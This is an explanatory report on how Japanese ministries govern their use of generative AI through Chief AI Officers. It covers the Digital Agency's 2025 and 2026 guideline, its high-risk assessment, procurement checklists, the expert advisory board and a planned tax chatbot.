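# Japan's Chief AI Officers: how ministries govern their use of generative AI

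## Why each ministry must have a Chief AI Officer, and who can hold the post

Each ministry and agency in Japan's national government must have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO, or AI統括責任者), the senior official who promotes its use of generative AI and oversees the risks. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, program code and similar content on request. The requirement dates from 27 May 2025, when the government adopted the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025; DS-920, "the guideline"), which sets binding internal rules for buying and using such software. A second edition followed on 12 June 2026.

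The Digital Agency, a national body founded in 2021, oversees the government's information systems. It drafted the guideline and helps the ministries apply it. An advisory board of experts on AI, risk and cybersecurity receives the CAIOs' reports.

### The agreement of 2023

Ministries had rules for generative AI before they had Chief AI Officers. On 8 May 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they reached an agreement on using it and similar services at work. They revised the agreement that September. The draft revision, the Council for the Promotion of Digital Society's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第２版）（案）* (2023), classified services by type of contract.

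Ordinary ChatGPT was in the stricter category. Anyone can use it by accepting standard terms, so a ministry has little chance of negotiating special security or data handling. Staff could not enter information that needed confidential handling, and they needed their organisation's approval even for harmless material. The draft also warned against "shadow IT", meaning cloud services that staff use without permission.

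A ministry could also handle some class 2 information (information that is not secret but must be protected) on a service under an individually negotiated contract, if it first reported its plan to a central AI Strategy Team and obtained the team's consent. The ministry had to assess the risks of the data, the prompts and the outputs, keep logs, collect feedback from users and initially limit who could use the service. It recorded all this on a usage-plan form with yes-or-no boxes. The Cabinet Office's membership list, *ＡＩ戦略チーム*, shows that Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the Prime Minister, led fourteen officials on the team from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the cybersecurity centre and several ministries.

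The last version of the agreement, the Digital Agency's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025), issued on 25 March, changed little except that reports now went to the executive board of an inter-ministry conference on AI strategy, which the government had set up in December 2024. The guideline replaced the agreement in May 2025.

The agreement had two gaps that help explain the new post. First, reporting depended on whether the data was confidential, so a ministry that put only public information into a tool did not have to report it, however much harm a wrong answer might do. As a result, the central government never knew about all of the ministries' AI use. Second, the agreement put nobody in charge of AI across a ministry. It relied on the roles in the government's cybersecurity standards, such as the officer who approves a cloud service and the manager who then looks after it.

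The Cabinet Office's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン（案）のポイント*, a one-page summary of the draft guideline, addressed both gaps. It listed a comprehensive view of the government's generative AI among the aims and described the CAIO as a new post in each ministry. Under the agreement, a ministry needed the centre's consent before it used protected information in a contracted service. Under the guideline, the ministry's own CAIO makes the final judgement on whether a use is high-risk, with advice from the advisory board.

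### How the guideline came about, and how far it binds

The Digital Agency wrote the guideline with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and took public comments from 28 March to 11 April 2025. The agency's draft of 25 April, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), already listed the CAIO among its key terms. The executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, the inter-ministry body that had made the ChatGPT agreement, approved the text on 27 May. The board held that meeting in writing, according to the agency's official English notice, *The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025).

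Revision began within eight months. In January 2026 the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026), a plan for the second edition, justified the revision on the grounds that the technology and its uses were developing so fast that unforeseen risks might appear. The draft revision was on the advisory board's agenda on 10 March, according to the Digital Agency's *第3回先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026), and the executive board adopted it in June as the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026).

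Both editions of the guideline are labelled "Normative" on the cover. In the Digital Agency's family of standard guidelines, this means that ministries must generally follow the document when they build and manage information systems. The guideline is an internal rule of the executive, not an act of parliament. It binds officials directly, but it affects companies that supply AI systems only through the tender documents and contracts that officials write.

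Neither edition's main text contains a sanction, so a ministry faces no penalty under the guideline for appointing its CAIO late or failing to report a risky system. The guideline also gives nobody outside the ministry the power to stop a project. However, the law that created the Digital Agency gives it unified supervision of the state's information-system projects, and the agency uses this power to check which generative AI systems a ministry plans to introduce and how the ministry is handling the risks. It passes what it learns to the advisory board, which can also demand a report on a project that the CAIO judged to be low-risk. Compliance therefore depends on the agency and the board seeing what ministries do, and on pressure between colleagues. That may well be enough for ministries that deal with the Digital Agency all year round, but it offers little against a ministry that is determined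 to delay.

### What the guideline covers, and from when

The first edition covered only text, including text from tools that also produced pictures. The second edition covers much more, but it works in two tiers.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules apply to | Systems that generate text with a large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text) | Systems that take in text or voice and produce text, images or voice |
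| Only the governance rules apply to | No further systems | Systems that take in images or video, systems that produce video, and AI agents |
| Outside the guideline | Systems with secret, security or public-order information | The same |
| Start | Governance in fiscal 2025; all the rules for systems that ministries buy or use from fiscal 2026 (April 2026) | CAIOs' own measures by 30 June 2026; governance rules for the wider range of systems from 1 July; the rest from 1 September |

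A ministry must keep track of systems in the governance tier, report on them and respond when something goes wrong, but the guideline prescribes no detailed steps for planning, buying and running them. Following Japan's AI guidelines for business, the guideline defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts at least partly autonomously towards a particular goal. The light treatment of agents has one exception. If a system lets staff build their own agents, the ministry must either restrict agents that act on unchecked outputs or require staff to report such agents before using them.

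The line between the tiers is odd in places. A tool that produces images comes under all the rules, while one that takes images as input comes under only the governance rules. On that wording, fewer rules apply to a system that reads photographs or scanned forms than to one that draws an illustration for a leaflet, although a misread form could do a citizen more harm.

The exclusions are the same in both editions. The guideline does not apply to systems that handle specially designated secrets, critical economic security information (a category created by a 2024 law) or documents that ministries must treat as secret. It also excludes systems with information on national security or public safety and order that is sensitive or could become so. The legal categories are reasonably clear, but the guideline does not define the broader exclusion further or name an official who decides whether a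 system falls under it. That exclusion could cover much of the work of a defence or police body, including some of the uses of AI that most affect people's rights. A CAIO there may oversee the office software but have no role under the guideline in the excluded systems.

The guideline is less strict for bodies outside the ministries. Independent administrative agencies, which carry out public tasks at arm's length from the ministries, should act in line with it, and local governments may use it as a reference.

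The start dates matter for judging the results. Ministries had to begin on governance, including appointing a CAIO, in fiscal 2025, but they had to follow the other rules only as far as possible for that year's systems. The first edition therefore applied in full for about five months, from April 2026 until the second edition replaced it on 1 September. After the new text was adopted on 12 June, CAIOs had only eighteen days to settle the measures it requires of them, chiefly their ministry's rules for staff and its procedure for AI failures.

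### Who can be a CAIO

Each ministry already has a chief digital officer (デジタル統括責任者), who is responsible for digitising its work as a whole, and deputies who assist. The CAIO takes over the AI part of that job, so the guideline expects the CAIO to be an official at the level of chief digital officer or deputy. A footnote allows the chief digital officer or a deputy to hold both posts. The expectation covers only rank, and neither edition of the guideline specifies knowledge of AI, a minimum share of working time or a fixed term.

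The main reason to choose a senior official who already runs digital policy is that the job requires authority. A CAIO has to issue rules for staff in every bureau, find out what systems those bureaus are using and tell some of them that their projects need outside review. A more junior specialist would struggle to do that. The guideline also treats the CAIO as the counterpart of the top executives in the guidelines for business, which suggests that the post is meant for someone with real authority.

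An official who already deals with a ministry's IT spending is also well placed to argue for an AI budget, or to hold back money from a weak project. The Digital Agency has built a generative AI service for government staff, called Gennai. Under a schedule published by the Cabinet Secretariat, each ministry is to request its own budget for full use of Gennai from fiscal 2027, after a trial with more than 100,000 officials.

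That advantage depends on the office supporting the CAIO. Each ministry has a central IT management office (PMO) that handles budget requests and spending plans for information systems. In June 2026 the Digital Agency's list of requests to the ministries, *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026), called for stronger PMOs. The agency argued that data, security and changes to working practice need attention before a ministry places an order, and that project teams cannot manage this alone. A CAIO with an understaffed PMO has the rank to raise these issues early but may not have enough people to resolve them.

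One argument against the double post is that a chief digital officer already has a whole ministry to digitise, which leaves less time for AI. The Social Cyber Institute's *AI "Accountable Officials" In the APS* (2025), an editorial about the Australian Public Service, raised this concern about a similar plan there, questioning whether agencies that add the role to an existing technology post can sustain enough focus and capability. The editorial is an opinion and offers no measurements, but its question also applies to Japan.

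The other worry is expertise, and the guideline does offer help with that. The Digital Agency runs a consultation desk for ministries' questions about AI and has assigned its own specialists to the ministries. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026) sets out the tasks of a CAIO, from AI strategy to the oversight of procurement, but it is dated March 2026, about nine months after ministries first had to create the post. A senior generalist can draw on these sources for expertise, but will find it harder to get enough time for the job.

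The CAIO's roles also conflict, because the same official must push the ministry to use more AI and decide which uses are dangerous enough to report. Where the CAIO is also the chief digital officer, some of the projects under review may come from that officer's own staff. Australia splits these roles. According to GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service*, an Australian government page, agencies had until 30 June 2026 to appoint CAIOs who drive adoption, while separate "accountable officials" oversee risk and governance. Japan deliberately combined the roles on the principle that promotion and risk management are inseparable. A single official can weigh benefits against risks without a dispute between offices, but the ministry has no second official responsible for raising objections.

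The rank seems right for a new post, since a CAIO whom the bureaus could ignore would achieve nothing. Beyond rank, however, the guideline leaves too much to each ministry. A full-time deputy with a background in AI would meet most of the objections, but the guideline only allows ministries to appoint one and does not require it.

It is hard to tell how ministries have used this freedom. A search found no public list of CAIOs, no individual names and no ministry's own appointment rules, though some ministries may have published theirs. The guideline does not require publication. Without names, outsiders cannot count how many CAIOs hold two posts or how many have worked with AI before.

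It is easier to find out who holds the job in the United States. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* covers the officials in charge of AI at the main federal agencies, and traces the post to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and a later memo from the Trump administration. These officials coordinate their agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage risk, much as their Japanese counterparts do. ITPro's *The White House wants US government agencies to hire a chief artificial intelligence officer* reported that the White House budget office also told agencies to publish a list of their AI uses, whereas the Japanese guideline has ministries send theirs to the advisory board. As in Japan, one person can hold two posts. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, has also begun to use the title of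 federal CAIO, according to FedScoop's *The US government has its first federal chief AI officer*.

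## What a Chief AI Officer must do when a ministry uses generative AI

The Digital Agency's guideline divides the work on a generative AI system among five roles. A planner proposes, buys and tests the system. A developer, usually a contractor, builds it. A provider, who is an official and not the software vendor, runs it once it is in service. Users are the staff who work with it. The CAIO oversees all this and must keep track of what the ministry is planning, buying and running, how it handles its data, and what has gone wrong.

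If a bureau wanted a tool to draft replies to companies asking about a permit, the planner, and later the provider, would do most of the daily work. The CAIO would set the ministry's rules, decide how risky the project is and help lead the response if the tool caused serious trouble.

### Rules for staff

The CAIO must write one set of rules for everyday use and another for risk cases, which are serious failures specific to generative AI. The guideline includes a template for the everyday rules.

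Under the template, staff must learn a system's limits before using it and accept that the provider may ask to see their prompts and the outputs. They may enter confidential or personal information only where the system's rules allow it. Before entering personal information that the ministry holds, they must make sure the supplier will not use it to train a model, since that could break the law on personal information. Staff remain accountable for any decision based on an output. They should check facts in proportion to the risk, and not use an output if they are in doubt.

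The copyright rule is harder to follow. Staff must always check that AI-generated material does not infringe anyone's rights, for instance by searching the internet for similar works. At the advisory board's meeting on 13 January 2026, one member, the lawyer Shibayama, called checking every output unrealistic and said ministries would gain more from promoting low-risk uses (デジタル庁, minutes of *第2回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード*, 2026). The adopted template still includes the duty, though officials are unlikely to search the web after every routine summary.

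Software could enforce some of these rules. At the board's March meeting, Hideto Kawasaki, the parliamentary vice-minister for digital affairs, suggested building limits on prompts into the systems so that the ban on entering confidential information would not depend on staff remembering it, according to the Digital Agency's minutes.

### The planner's risk analysis

The planner starts by setting out what the tool is for and what it should achieve, then analyses the risks of that particular use, finds ways to reduce them and plans how to maintain quality after launch. The guideline recommends a team that includes both people who know the work and people who know AI. For the permit tool, the permit staff would know which wrong answers could hurt a company, and the technical staff would know what might cause them.

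The planner must also arrange access controls and logs of the system's inputs and outputs. They must consider whether the ministry could use a shared government service instead of a separate system, since sharing may cost less.

The guideline lets ministries adjust the effort to the project. A short trial does not need every safeguard a finished service needs, and a tool that only searches internal documents may not need controls on harmful content.

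### The high-risk test

The CAIO works with the planner to decide whether the use is likely to be high-risk. A short form, the high-risk assessment sheet, gives a provisional answer based on three questions, down from four in the Digital Agency's original 2025 edition.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the work | Could negligence have a serious effect? | Could a defect in the AI's output, such as an error, have a serious effect? |
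| Users | People outside the ministries; officials in several ministries; officials in one ministry | The general public; specified outsiders who can judge the output; officials in several ministries; officials in one ministry |
| Data | Does the system store or learn from class 2 or personal information, only handle it, or not handle it? | No question |
| Review | Do officials judge the output before use? | Do "officials or others" judge the output before use? |

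The first question covers work that greatly affects people's basic rights or safety, work that affects life, health or property, and work that seriously affects a company's business. It also covers sensitive policy fields, tasks that require a professional qualification and decisions that officials must be able to explain well. The revision added the item on companies and removed the word "negligence" because, according to the Digital Agency's slides, it was unclear what the word referred to or whose negligence it meant.

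If an error could have a serious effect, the use is likely to be high-risk. If not, and the users are officials or specified outsiders, the use is low-risk if somebody judges the output and high-risk otherwise. It no longer matters whether the officials work in one ministry or several, because all must follow staff rules and take training. A tool for the general public presumably still counts as high-risk even when errors would do little harm. The 2025 test put all use by outsiders in that category, and the revision relaxed this only for outsiders who can judge the output.

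In 2025 the CAIO had to base the final decision on the sheet, but the Digital Agency's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the sheet is now only a reference. The CAIO should also consider how people will use the system in practice.

When a use looks high-risk, the CAIO reports the project's purpose, safeguards and quality plan to the advisory board, and decides on the risk level after hearing its advice. If information security is involved, the ministry's chief information security officer joins the discussion. A high-risk rating does not stop a project, because government policy is to support ambitious uses that have proper safeguards. The duty to report continues after launch, because circumstances can change and a ministry may discover only later that a system contains generative AI.

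### Why the question about data disappeared

The Digital Agency expected ministries to use much more class 2 and personal information in their AI tools. According to its slides, a system could count as high-risk under the 2025 test because of such data, even if the ministry had taken proper steps against leaks. The agency replaced the test's question about such data with protections in the rules for all systems. Ministries must set access according to how the information is classified. If a system learns from what users enter, they must also address the risk that it will reveal those entries to other people.

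Yukihiko Okada, a professor at the University of Tsukuba and a member of the board, broadly supported the new test. But in January he warned that members of the public who saw only the deletion might worry, and he proposed keeping a note about data. According to the Digital Agency's minutes, the secretariat agreed and promised to clarify the link to the existing security rules.

The adopted guideline only partly does this. It lists protections for personal data among the planner's and provider's duties, but the pages on the high-risk test do not mention personal data.

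The change is reasonable because leaks and wrong answers are different problems, and a security rule that applies to every system protects data better than a question that only sends some projects to a board. However, when a system learns from personal information but its answers seem harmless and an official reviews them, the board has one less reason to examine it before it goes into service.

### Three examples

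The guideline gives three example cases. In the first, an AI error affects the result of an administrative procedure and forces a company to stop operating. This possible harm alone makes the use potentially high-risk, whoever uses the system.

The second is a search tool for people who have registered on a website. It summarises the government services that match their needs and leads them to the page for the right procedure. The guideline rates it low-risk because errors would not be serious, the users are a specified group of outsiders, and a person judges the output.

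This rating seems inconsistent with the test's wording. Specified outsiders must be able to judge an output using their knowledge of AI or of the work, and the guideline gives local governments and companies as examples. A person who registers on a website may know nothing about either. If registration alone were enough, a ministry could move many public services into the low-risk group by asking people to create an account. A better reason for the low rating is that the tool leads to an official page, where the person can check the details before acting.

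The third case is an email tool that writes and sends a reply to each message without an official checking the reply. That makes the tool high-risk, even though the work is not serious and the users all belong to one ministry. Under the 2025 test, a system with unreviewed output could still be low-risk if the work was not serious and the system stayed within one ministry. The agency dropped that exception when it brought AI agents into the test, because it could not say in general what harm agents might do.

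The email case also shows that the second question, about users, takes no account of who receives the output. The tool counts as one that a single ministry uses, even though its replies may go to people outside the ministry. The last question does address this danger.

### Buying the system

The guideline gives the planner a procurement checklist for the tender documents and a second checklist for the contract.

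The procurement checklist has 33 requirements. Twenty normally apply to every purchase, seven apply only under certain conditions, and six can earn a bidder extra points. The standard requirements include protection against manipulated prompts and a way to check what an answer is based on. If the public will use the system, the supplier must make its output distinguishable from a human's. The checklist suggests ways to meet each requirement, but a supplier can propose others.

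The contract checklist covers, among other things, who may use the data. Without a clause on this, a supplier might be free to reuse what officials type, so the contract should state the permitted purposes and whether the supplier may train a model on it. Quality is harder to specify, because a supplier may be unable to guarantee a given level of accuracy when the result depends on another company's model. In that case, the checklist recommends that the ministry pay for technical work to improve the model's output and still list the parts of the system that the supplier must deliver.

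When a service comes with standard terms, the planner must check whether those terms conflict with the checklists, and must consider a separate contract if the terms leave out something important.

Companies worry about the burden of complying. At the March meeting Miho Naganuma, who represents Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, asked that demands for information about training data and the inner workings of models be realistic, since companies treat these as trade secrets. She also wanted outside certificates to count towards the requirements. According to the Digital Agency's minutes, the secretariat declined to use certificates for the time being. On trade secrets, it pointed out that under the draft, planners should seek information about training data only as far as they reasonably need it to deal with risks. The adopted guideline keeps this limit.

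Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) contributed to this part of the guideline. Besides its guidebook for CAIOs, which the board member Kitamura announced at the same meeting, AISI wrote a companion manual on appointing a CAIO and organising AI governance. The procurement checklist takes from the manual two ways to avoid depending on one supplier, which a CAIO can ask for before the ministry signs a contract. The first is to use standard interfaces and keep the AI components loosely connected. The second is to put an adapter layer between the model and the rest of the system, so that the ministry has an "exit strategy" if it wants to change models or suppliers. For the permit tool, the ministry could then replace the model without rebuilding the case files and forms around it.

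### Testing, and agents that staff build

Before release, the planner tests the system with realistic inputs and checks its answers for quality, bias and anything forbidden in that field. The guideline also suggests red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. For a public service, members of the public may take part in the tests.

The planner then writes rules for that system and explains its limits to users. If the public will use the system, the ministry should prepare terms of use and ask each person to accept them. Kitamura warned in January that such terms should not put too much responsibility on citizens, who cannot see how a generative AI system works, and the secretariat accepted the warning.

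Some systems let staff build their own AI agents. Testing a system before release cannot cover these agents because they do not exist yet. The 2026 rule therefore requires the ministry either to restrict agents that act on unchecked outputs or to have staff report them before use. Staff can report to the provider or the CAIO, and a provider who receives a report must pass it on to the CAIO.

Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University asked at the March meeting what kind of agent the agency had in mind. The secretariat described one that connects to other applications and answers email automatically, and said large suppliers already offer such agents. Yoshinaga questioned whether reporting every one would overload the CAIO. The secretariat replied that staff could tell the provider first, but that the CAIO must eventually hear about it.

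Without the rule, an official could turn an approved tool into an unreviewed one in an afternoon. Its weakness is that it relies on the person who built the agent to recognise that nobody is checking the output, and to report it. A technical block would be more reliable but would prevent some useful automation.

### Monitoring and audit

After launch, where logs are available, the provider checks samples of prompts and outputs for poor answers, bias, personal information and use unrelated to work. User surveys can reveal problems that don't appear in the logs. Before switching to a major new version of the model, the provider must check quality, security and cost again. This rule is sensible because a supplier's update can change a tool's behaviour after the ministry has tested it.

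Reading officials' prompts can be sensitive. In January the secretariat told the board that it had not examined prompts on Gennai, the government's own AI service, to find out what staff used the chat function for. It had seen no need to, and other ministries were worried about leaks. Kentaro Torisawa, a board member from a national research institute, suggested letting a language model sort the prompts by purpose. This might make monitoring easier, but it would still involve analysing what officials had typed.

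Each ministry's IT management office (PMO) audits its information systems. The CAIO must take part in audits of generative AI, which should check whether the safeguards promised for high-risk systems are in place. The guideline encourages CAIOs to share useful findings with the advisory board. These audits are internal, and the CAIO may be helping to examine safeguards they accepted at the planning stage. An outside auditor would be better placed to question that decision.

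### When something goes wrong

A risk case is an event, or a sign of one, in which a risk specific to generative AI could have serious effects. The guideline's examples include discriminatory output, dangerous content, a false answer that harms the person who relied on it or someone else, and a copyright holder's demand to remove material. The 2026 edition added a synthetic voice that resembles a celebrity's, a strange-looking image in a public document, and a faulty transcription that makes an important record inaccurate.

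According to the Digital Agency's October 2025 slides, users and providers report risk cases to the CAIO. The CAIO and the provider lead the response. The CAIO informs the advisory board's secretariat when the case occurs and again after the ministry has dealt with it. The secretariat collects the lessons and can advise ministries.

Other procedures may apply at the same time. If an attacker corrupts a model's training data and the model then produces biased answers, the ministry follows its usual procedure for security incidents, with the AI team's help. Leaks of personal information also have their own procedure. The ministry may need data from the supplier to find the cause of an incident, so the planner should consider a contract clause that requires the supplier to cooperate.

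The reporting rule leaves a lot to the judgement of staff. A risk case is serious by definition, but the template tells staff to report only the "particularly serious" ones promptly, and it sets no deadline in hours or days. An official who spots a false answer before it causes harm could easily decide that there is nothing to report, although the definition includes warning signs. In January Shibayama asked for near misses to be collected centrally, as well as incidents. The secretariat promised to share risk cases with the board, which does not quite meet his request.

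### Will CAIOs judge alike, and can they keep up?

Naganuma put both questions to the board in March. She feared that ministries would reach different decisions if each CAIO had too much freedom to judge what counts as a serious effect. Keidanren's member companies had already asked for concrete examples. The secretariat answered that there were still few high-risk projects and that it would consider more detailed criteria as cases accumulated. It said the Digital Agency's consultation desk was keeping the differences from growing too large in the meantime.

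The permit tool supports her point. One CAIO might call it low-risk because the drafting is routine and an official reads each reply. Another might report it to the board because wrong advice could stop a company from trading. Both could defend their decision under the guideline. The desk can help a CAIO who is unsure, but consulting it is optional, and a CAIO who feels certain has no reason to ask. The first of the guideline's three examples helps only with extreme cases. A published set of borderline decisions would help more, and the agency could start one with the few cases it has.

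Naganuma also worried that the CAIO's work could become enormous, as companies were also finding, and that agents would change what a CAIO has to watch. She asked how the government would help CAIOs adapt. The secretariat replied that CAIOs share knowledge at the liaison meeting, and that they and their support staff follow the board's discussions. These measures help CAIOs stay informed but do not reduce their workload.

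The revision drops the question about data, which should reduce the number of projects that look high-risk. It also treats all unreviewed output as high-risk, which will increase the number. Each agent that staff build without human review can add another case for the CAIO to assess and perhaps report to the board. Planners and providers can prepare the papers, but they cannot make the decision.

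Kawasaki shared the worry that human checks would become unmanageable. Torisawa thought AI might eventually write the summaries of ministries' reports. Shibayama wanted better sharing of past cases, since the guideline was already very long. Automation could save time on logs and paperwork, but it would help less with deciding whether an error is serious, which is also where CAIOs are most likely to disagree.

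## How the Digital Agency and the advisory board coordinate the ministries

The Digital Agency's periodic report for the end of 2025 covered 25 ministries and agencies, according to the agency's slides. The Digital Agency tries to keep their CAIOs' work roughly consistent by reviewing planned systems, answering questions, holding meetings, supplying training material and serving as secretariat to the advisory board, which provides outside expertise.

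### What the agency does

The review of planned systems has the strongest legal basis, because the agency conducts it under its supervisory power. According to *First Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2025), the Digital Agency's record of the board's first meeting, the agency asks ministries that develop a system for indicators of what it should achieve. The agency is less strict about staff who use free tools with class 1 information, since it wants people to try AI without extra paperwork.

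The review works better if the ministry's central IT management office (PMO) has already examined the project, but many PMOs are short of people. The government allotted them 33 extra posts for fiscal 2025, but a survey that June found that ministries had filled, or expected to fill, only 22, according to the Digital Agency. As an example of good work, the agency cited a PMO that helped a section with no experience of such projects give its ministry's staff a generative AI service about five months after the first idea, partly by collecting examples from other ministries.

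The consultation desk handles questions about particular projects. At the board's March 2026 meeting, the lawyer Shibayama described an official who wants to use AI for meeting minutes and needs to know whether another ministry has done so, with which service and on what conditions. The secretariat replied that the desk could share such examples and sometimes interviewed ministries for details, though it was still building its collection, according to the Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026).

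The CAIO liaison meeting is for news that cannot wait for a new edition of the guideline. Board member Kitamura argued in March that revising rules every six months to a year was too slow for AI, and suggested something like software release notes. The secretariat pointed to the liaison meeting, where it can warn all the CAIOs about a new problem faster than it can revise the guideline, though a warning does not change the binding text.

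The agency also gives ministries training material on the guideline. In January the secretariat told the board it planned shared courses on the basics and on Gennai, with more advanced courses to follow, according to the Digital Agency's minutes.

As secretariat, the agency analyses the ministries' reports, writes most of the board's papers and answers members' questions. It also drafted the guideline and runs Gennai, so the board depends heavily on the agency's own papers when it considers whether either is working. The arrangement is practical because no other body knows the ministries' systems as well, but it makes the members' independence more important.

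### Advice without a veto

The advisory board can demand reports, but the CAIO makes the final decision on risk, so a ministry could hear the board's objections and still go ahead.

Kitamura told the first meeting that the board should act as the CAIOs' partner, with experts supplementing their work to keep them from being overburdened. Ministries may be more open with an adviser than with a regulator, but the board has no formal way to respond if a CAIO ignores good advice.

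### Who sits on the board

The Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, a body of ministers, had the proposal to create the board on its agenda on 13 June 2025, as the Digital Agency's *6th meeting held in Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society* (2025) shows. The board has six tasks in practice:

- receiving the ministries' periodic reports
- advising on high-risk projects
- considering how to stop risk cases from happening again
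- spreading good practice
- following developments in Japan and abroad
- helping to revise the guideline.

Ministries had reported no risk cases by the end of 2025, so the board had not yet had to deal with one.

The board's chair must be an outside expert, and the members agreed on Kadobayashi before the first meeting. The board had ten members by April 2026. Okada, Yoshinaga and Torisawa are researchers. Nabatame often speaks from a private-sector viewpoint, and Yuasa has raised questions of administrative law. Sakuma, of the AI Governance Association, whose members are mostly big companies, joined the board's discussions in 2026.

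Naganuma, who speaks for Keidanren, appears to be the Miho Naganuma whom Cabinet Office minutes from November 2025 list as a specialist at the electronics company NEC. NEC is one of five companies whose language models the government is testing in Gennai. Members from industry know what suppliers can deliver, but an overlap like this is a good reason to publish members' interests alongside their names.

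AISI takes part mainly through Kitamura, who tells the board about its work. That work includes free software for evaluating AI systems, which can automate some red teaming, and a guide to responding to AI incidents. According to the Digital Agency, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called in December 2025 for AISI to grow towards 200 people, the size of its British counterpart.

### What the board has discussed, and what stays private

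The Digital Agency's web page for its Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board lists six meetings, the latest on 29 September 2026. The first five dealt with the following:

| Meeting | Main business |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Choice of chair, first periodic reports, possible changes to the guideline |
| 13 January 2026 | Gennai, the tax chatbot, the plan for revising the guideline |
| 10 March 2026 | Periodic reports, developments abroad, the draft revision |
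| 30 April 2026 (in writing) | Approval of the revision |
| 14 July 2026 | AI agents, the Ministry of Defense's use of AI, AI governance in companies |

The board publishes summaries of its discussions but withholds some papers so that people can speak freely, according to the Digital Agency's March minutes. In March it withheld drafts of a reference sheet on intellectual property and of advice on terms of use for public AI systems. In July it withheld the Ministry of Defense's presentation on advanced uses of AI, including AI agents. The published record shows only that the presentation took place and that members asked questions and gave opinions.

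Ordinary citizens have an obvious interest in seeing draft advice on terms of use before ministries start to rely on it, because those terms will affect them. There are good reasons to keep some defence material private, but they don't apply to this advice.

The July meeting also raised whether ministries know about all the AI they use. Sakuma described a survey of about 50 companies, in which 64% admitted gaps in their knowledge of their own AI uses and about 87% admitted gaps concerning their outside partners. Suppliers sometimes add AI to existing software through an update, so a company can acquire it without buying an AI product. The secretariat believed that ministries were aware of the AI they used, but accepted that it had to keep checking for omissions, according to the Digital Agency's *The 5th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026). It based this belief largely on ministries'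 own reports, which would not include tools the ministries had overlooked.

AI agents are this year's main topic. The secretariat wants to know whether it can write binding rules for them or should rely on guidance. Shibayama advised controlling what agents may do and what information they can access, and warned against requiring human confirmation too often. Kadobayashi thought the government would lean towards human involvement because people expect the government to be infallible. The board still has to decide how much human checking is enough.

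### The tax chatbot

The National Tax Agency wants to put a generative AI chatbot on its website. Its existing chatbot, which chooses from prepared answers, received 12.53 million questions in fiscal 2024, but the agency's telephone centres still take about 5.81 million calls a year. With the new chatbot, a taxpayer could type that they went to hospital a lot last year and ask how much tax they would get back. The system would interpret the question, search the agency's website and give a summary with links to the source pages.

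The tax agency asked the board's secretariat for advice. On 21 November 2025 Nabatame, Okada and Shibayama met officials from the tax agency and the Digital Agency online, in the board's first working group. According to the Digital Agency's report, the group discussed how to limit the risks and make the tool useful enough to reduce calls.

The advice on wrong answers was to separate cases where the chatbot misunderstands a vague question from cases where it understands the question but invents the answer. To deal with misunderstandings, the chatbot could restate the question and ask the user to confirm it with a yes or no before answering. Where clearly wrong answers were likely, it should direct people to a human.

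The group also warned that bots could flood the service with requests. Suppliers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so an attack or a prank could leave the tax agency with a large bill.

According to the legal advice, one false answer from the chatbot would not automatically make the tax agency liable, because users would accept a notice saying that it gives general information and can make mistakes. That protection would be weaker if the agency released the chatbot with a serious defect or kept it running despite poor accuracy, since this could look like gross negligence. The report records no accuracy target, though one would help the agency recognise when accuracy was poor enough to create that risk.

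The group recommended showing people how to phrase questions and suggesting follow-up questions. It also wanted the tax agency to plan the chatbot and the telephone service together, sending people to the AI first and to a human if they were not satisfied. One concern was that most callers may be older people who would not use a chatbot, so the number of calls might hardly fall.

The tax agency identified another risk from its own work. Tax law changes every year, so an answer based on the newest rules could be wrong for someone asking about an earlier year's return.

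When the full board discussed the case in January, Torisawa pointed out that an answer can also mislead by leaving something out. When he once had to declare a property sale, he found so many special rules that he hired a tax accountant. A chatbot might state the general rule correctly but miss the exception that applied to the user. He suggested briefing the staff who take over from the chatbot on the points users tend to overlook.

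This advice is useful and came early enough to redesign the chatbot, which the secretariat expects to start in 2028. For follow-up, the secretariat promised only to pass on the board's comments and to keep members informed if the tax agency consulted the working group again. A scheduled review before launch would be better, because the board has so far advised only on a plan, without a tool that anyone can test.

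The board's remit also does not cover some AI that may matter more to individual taxpayers. The National Tax Agency's *国税庁におけるAIの活用* (2026) describes a predictive model that scores the risk that someone has underreported their tax. Tax offices across the country use the results, but staff make the final decision on whom to audit. The guideline does not apply to this model because it covers only generative AI.

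### Revising the guideline

The revision began at the board's first meeting, where members criticised several parts of the 2025 text. Yuasa thought it might be too strict to treat a use as high-risk whenever it involved personal information, since most government uses would. Torisawa objected to a requirement in the procurement checklist that outputs contain no harmful bias. He said that nobody could guarantee this, and that a supplier could not tell whether the government expected success every time or nine times out of ten. The secretariat replied that it wanted suppliers to reduce the risk, not eliminate it, and agreed to look at the wording.

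In December 2025 Naganuma interviewed companies connected with Keidanren. None opposed extending the guideline beyond text, and many thought the extension necessary to keep government and business from diverging. The companies supported frequent updates, even before best practices were established. They also complained that the government had published so many AI guidelines that it was hard to tell which took priority, and asked for clearer cross-references.

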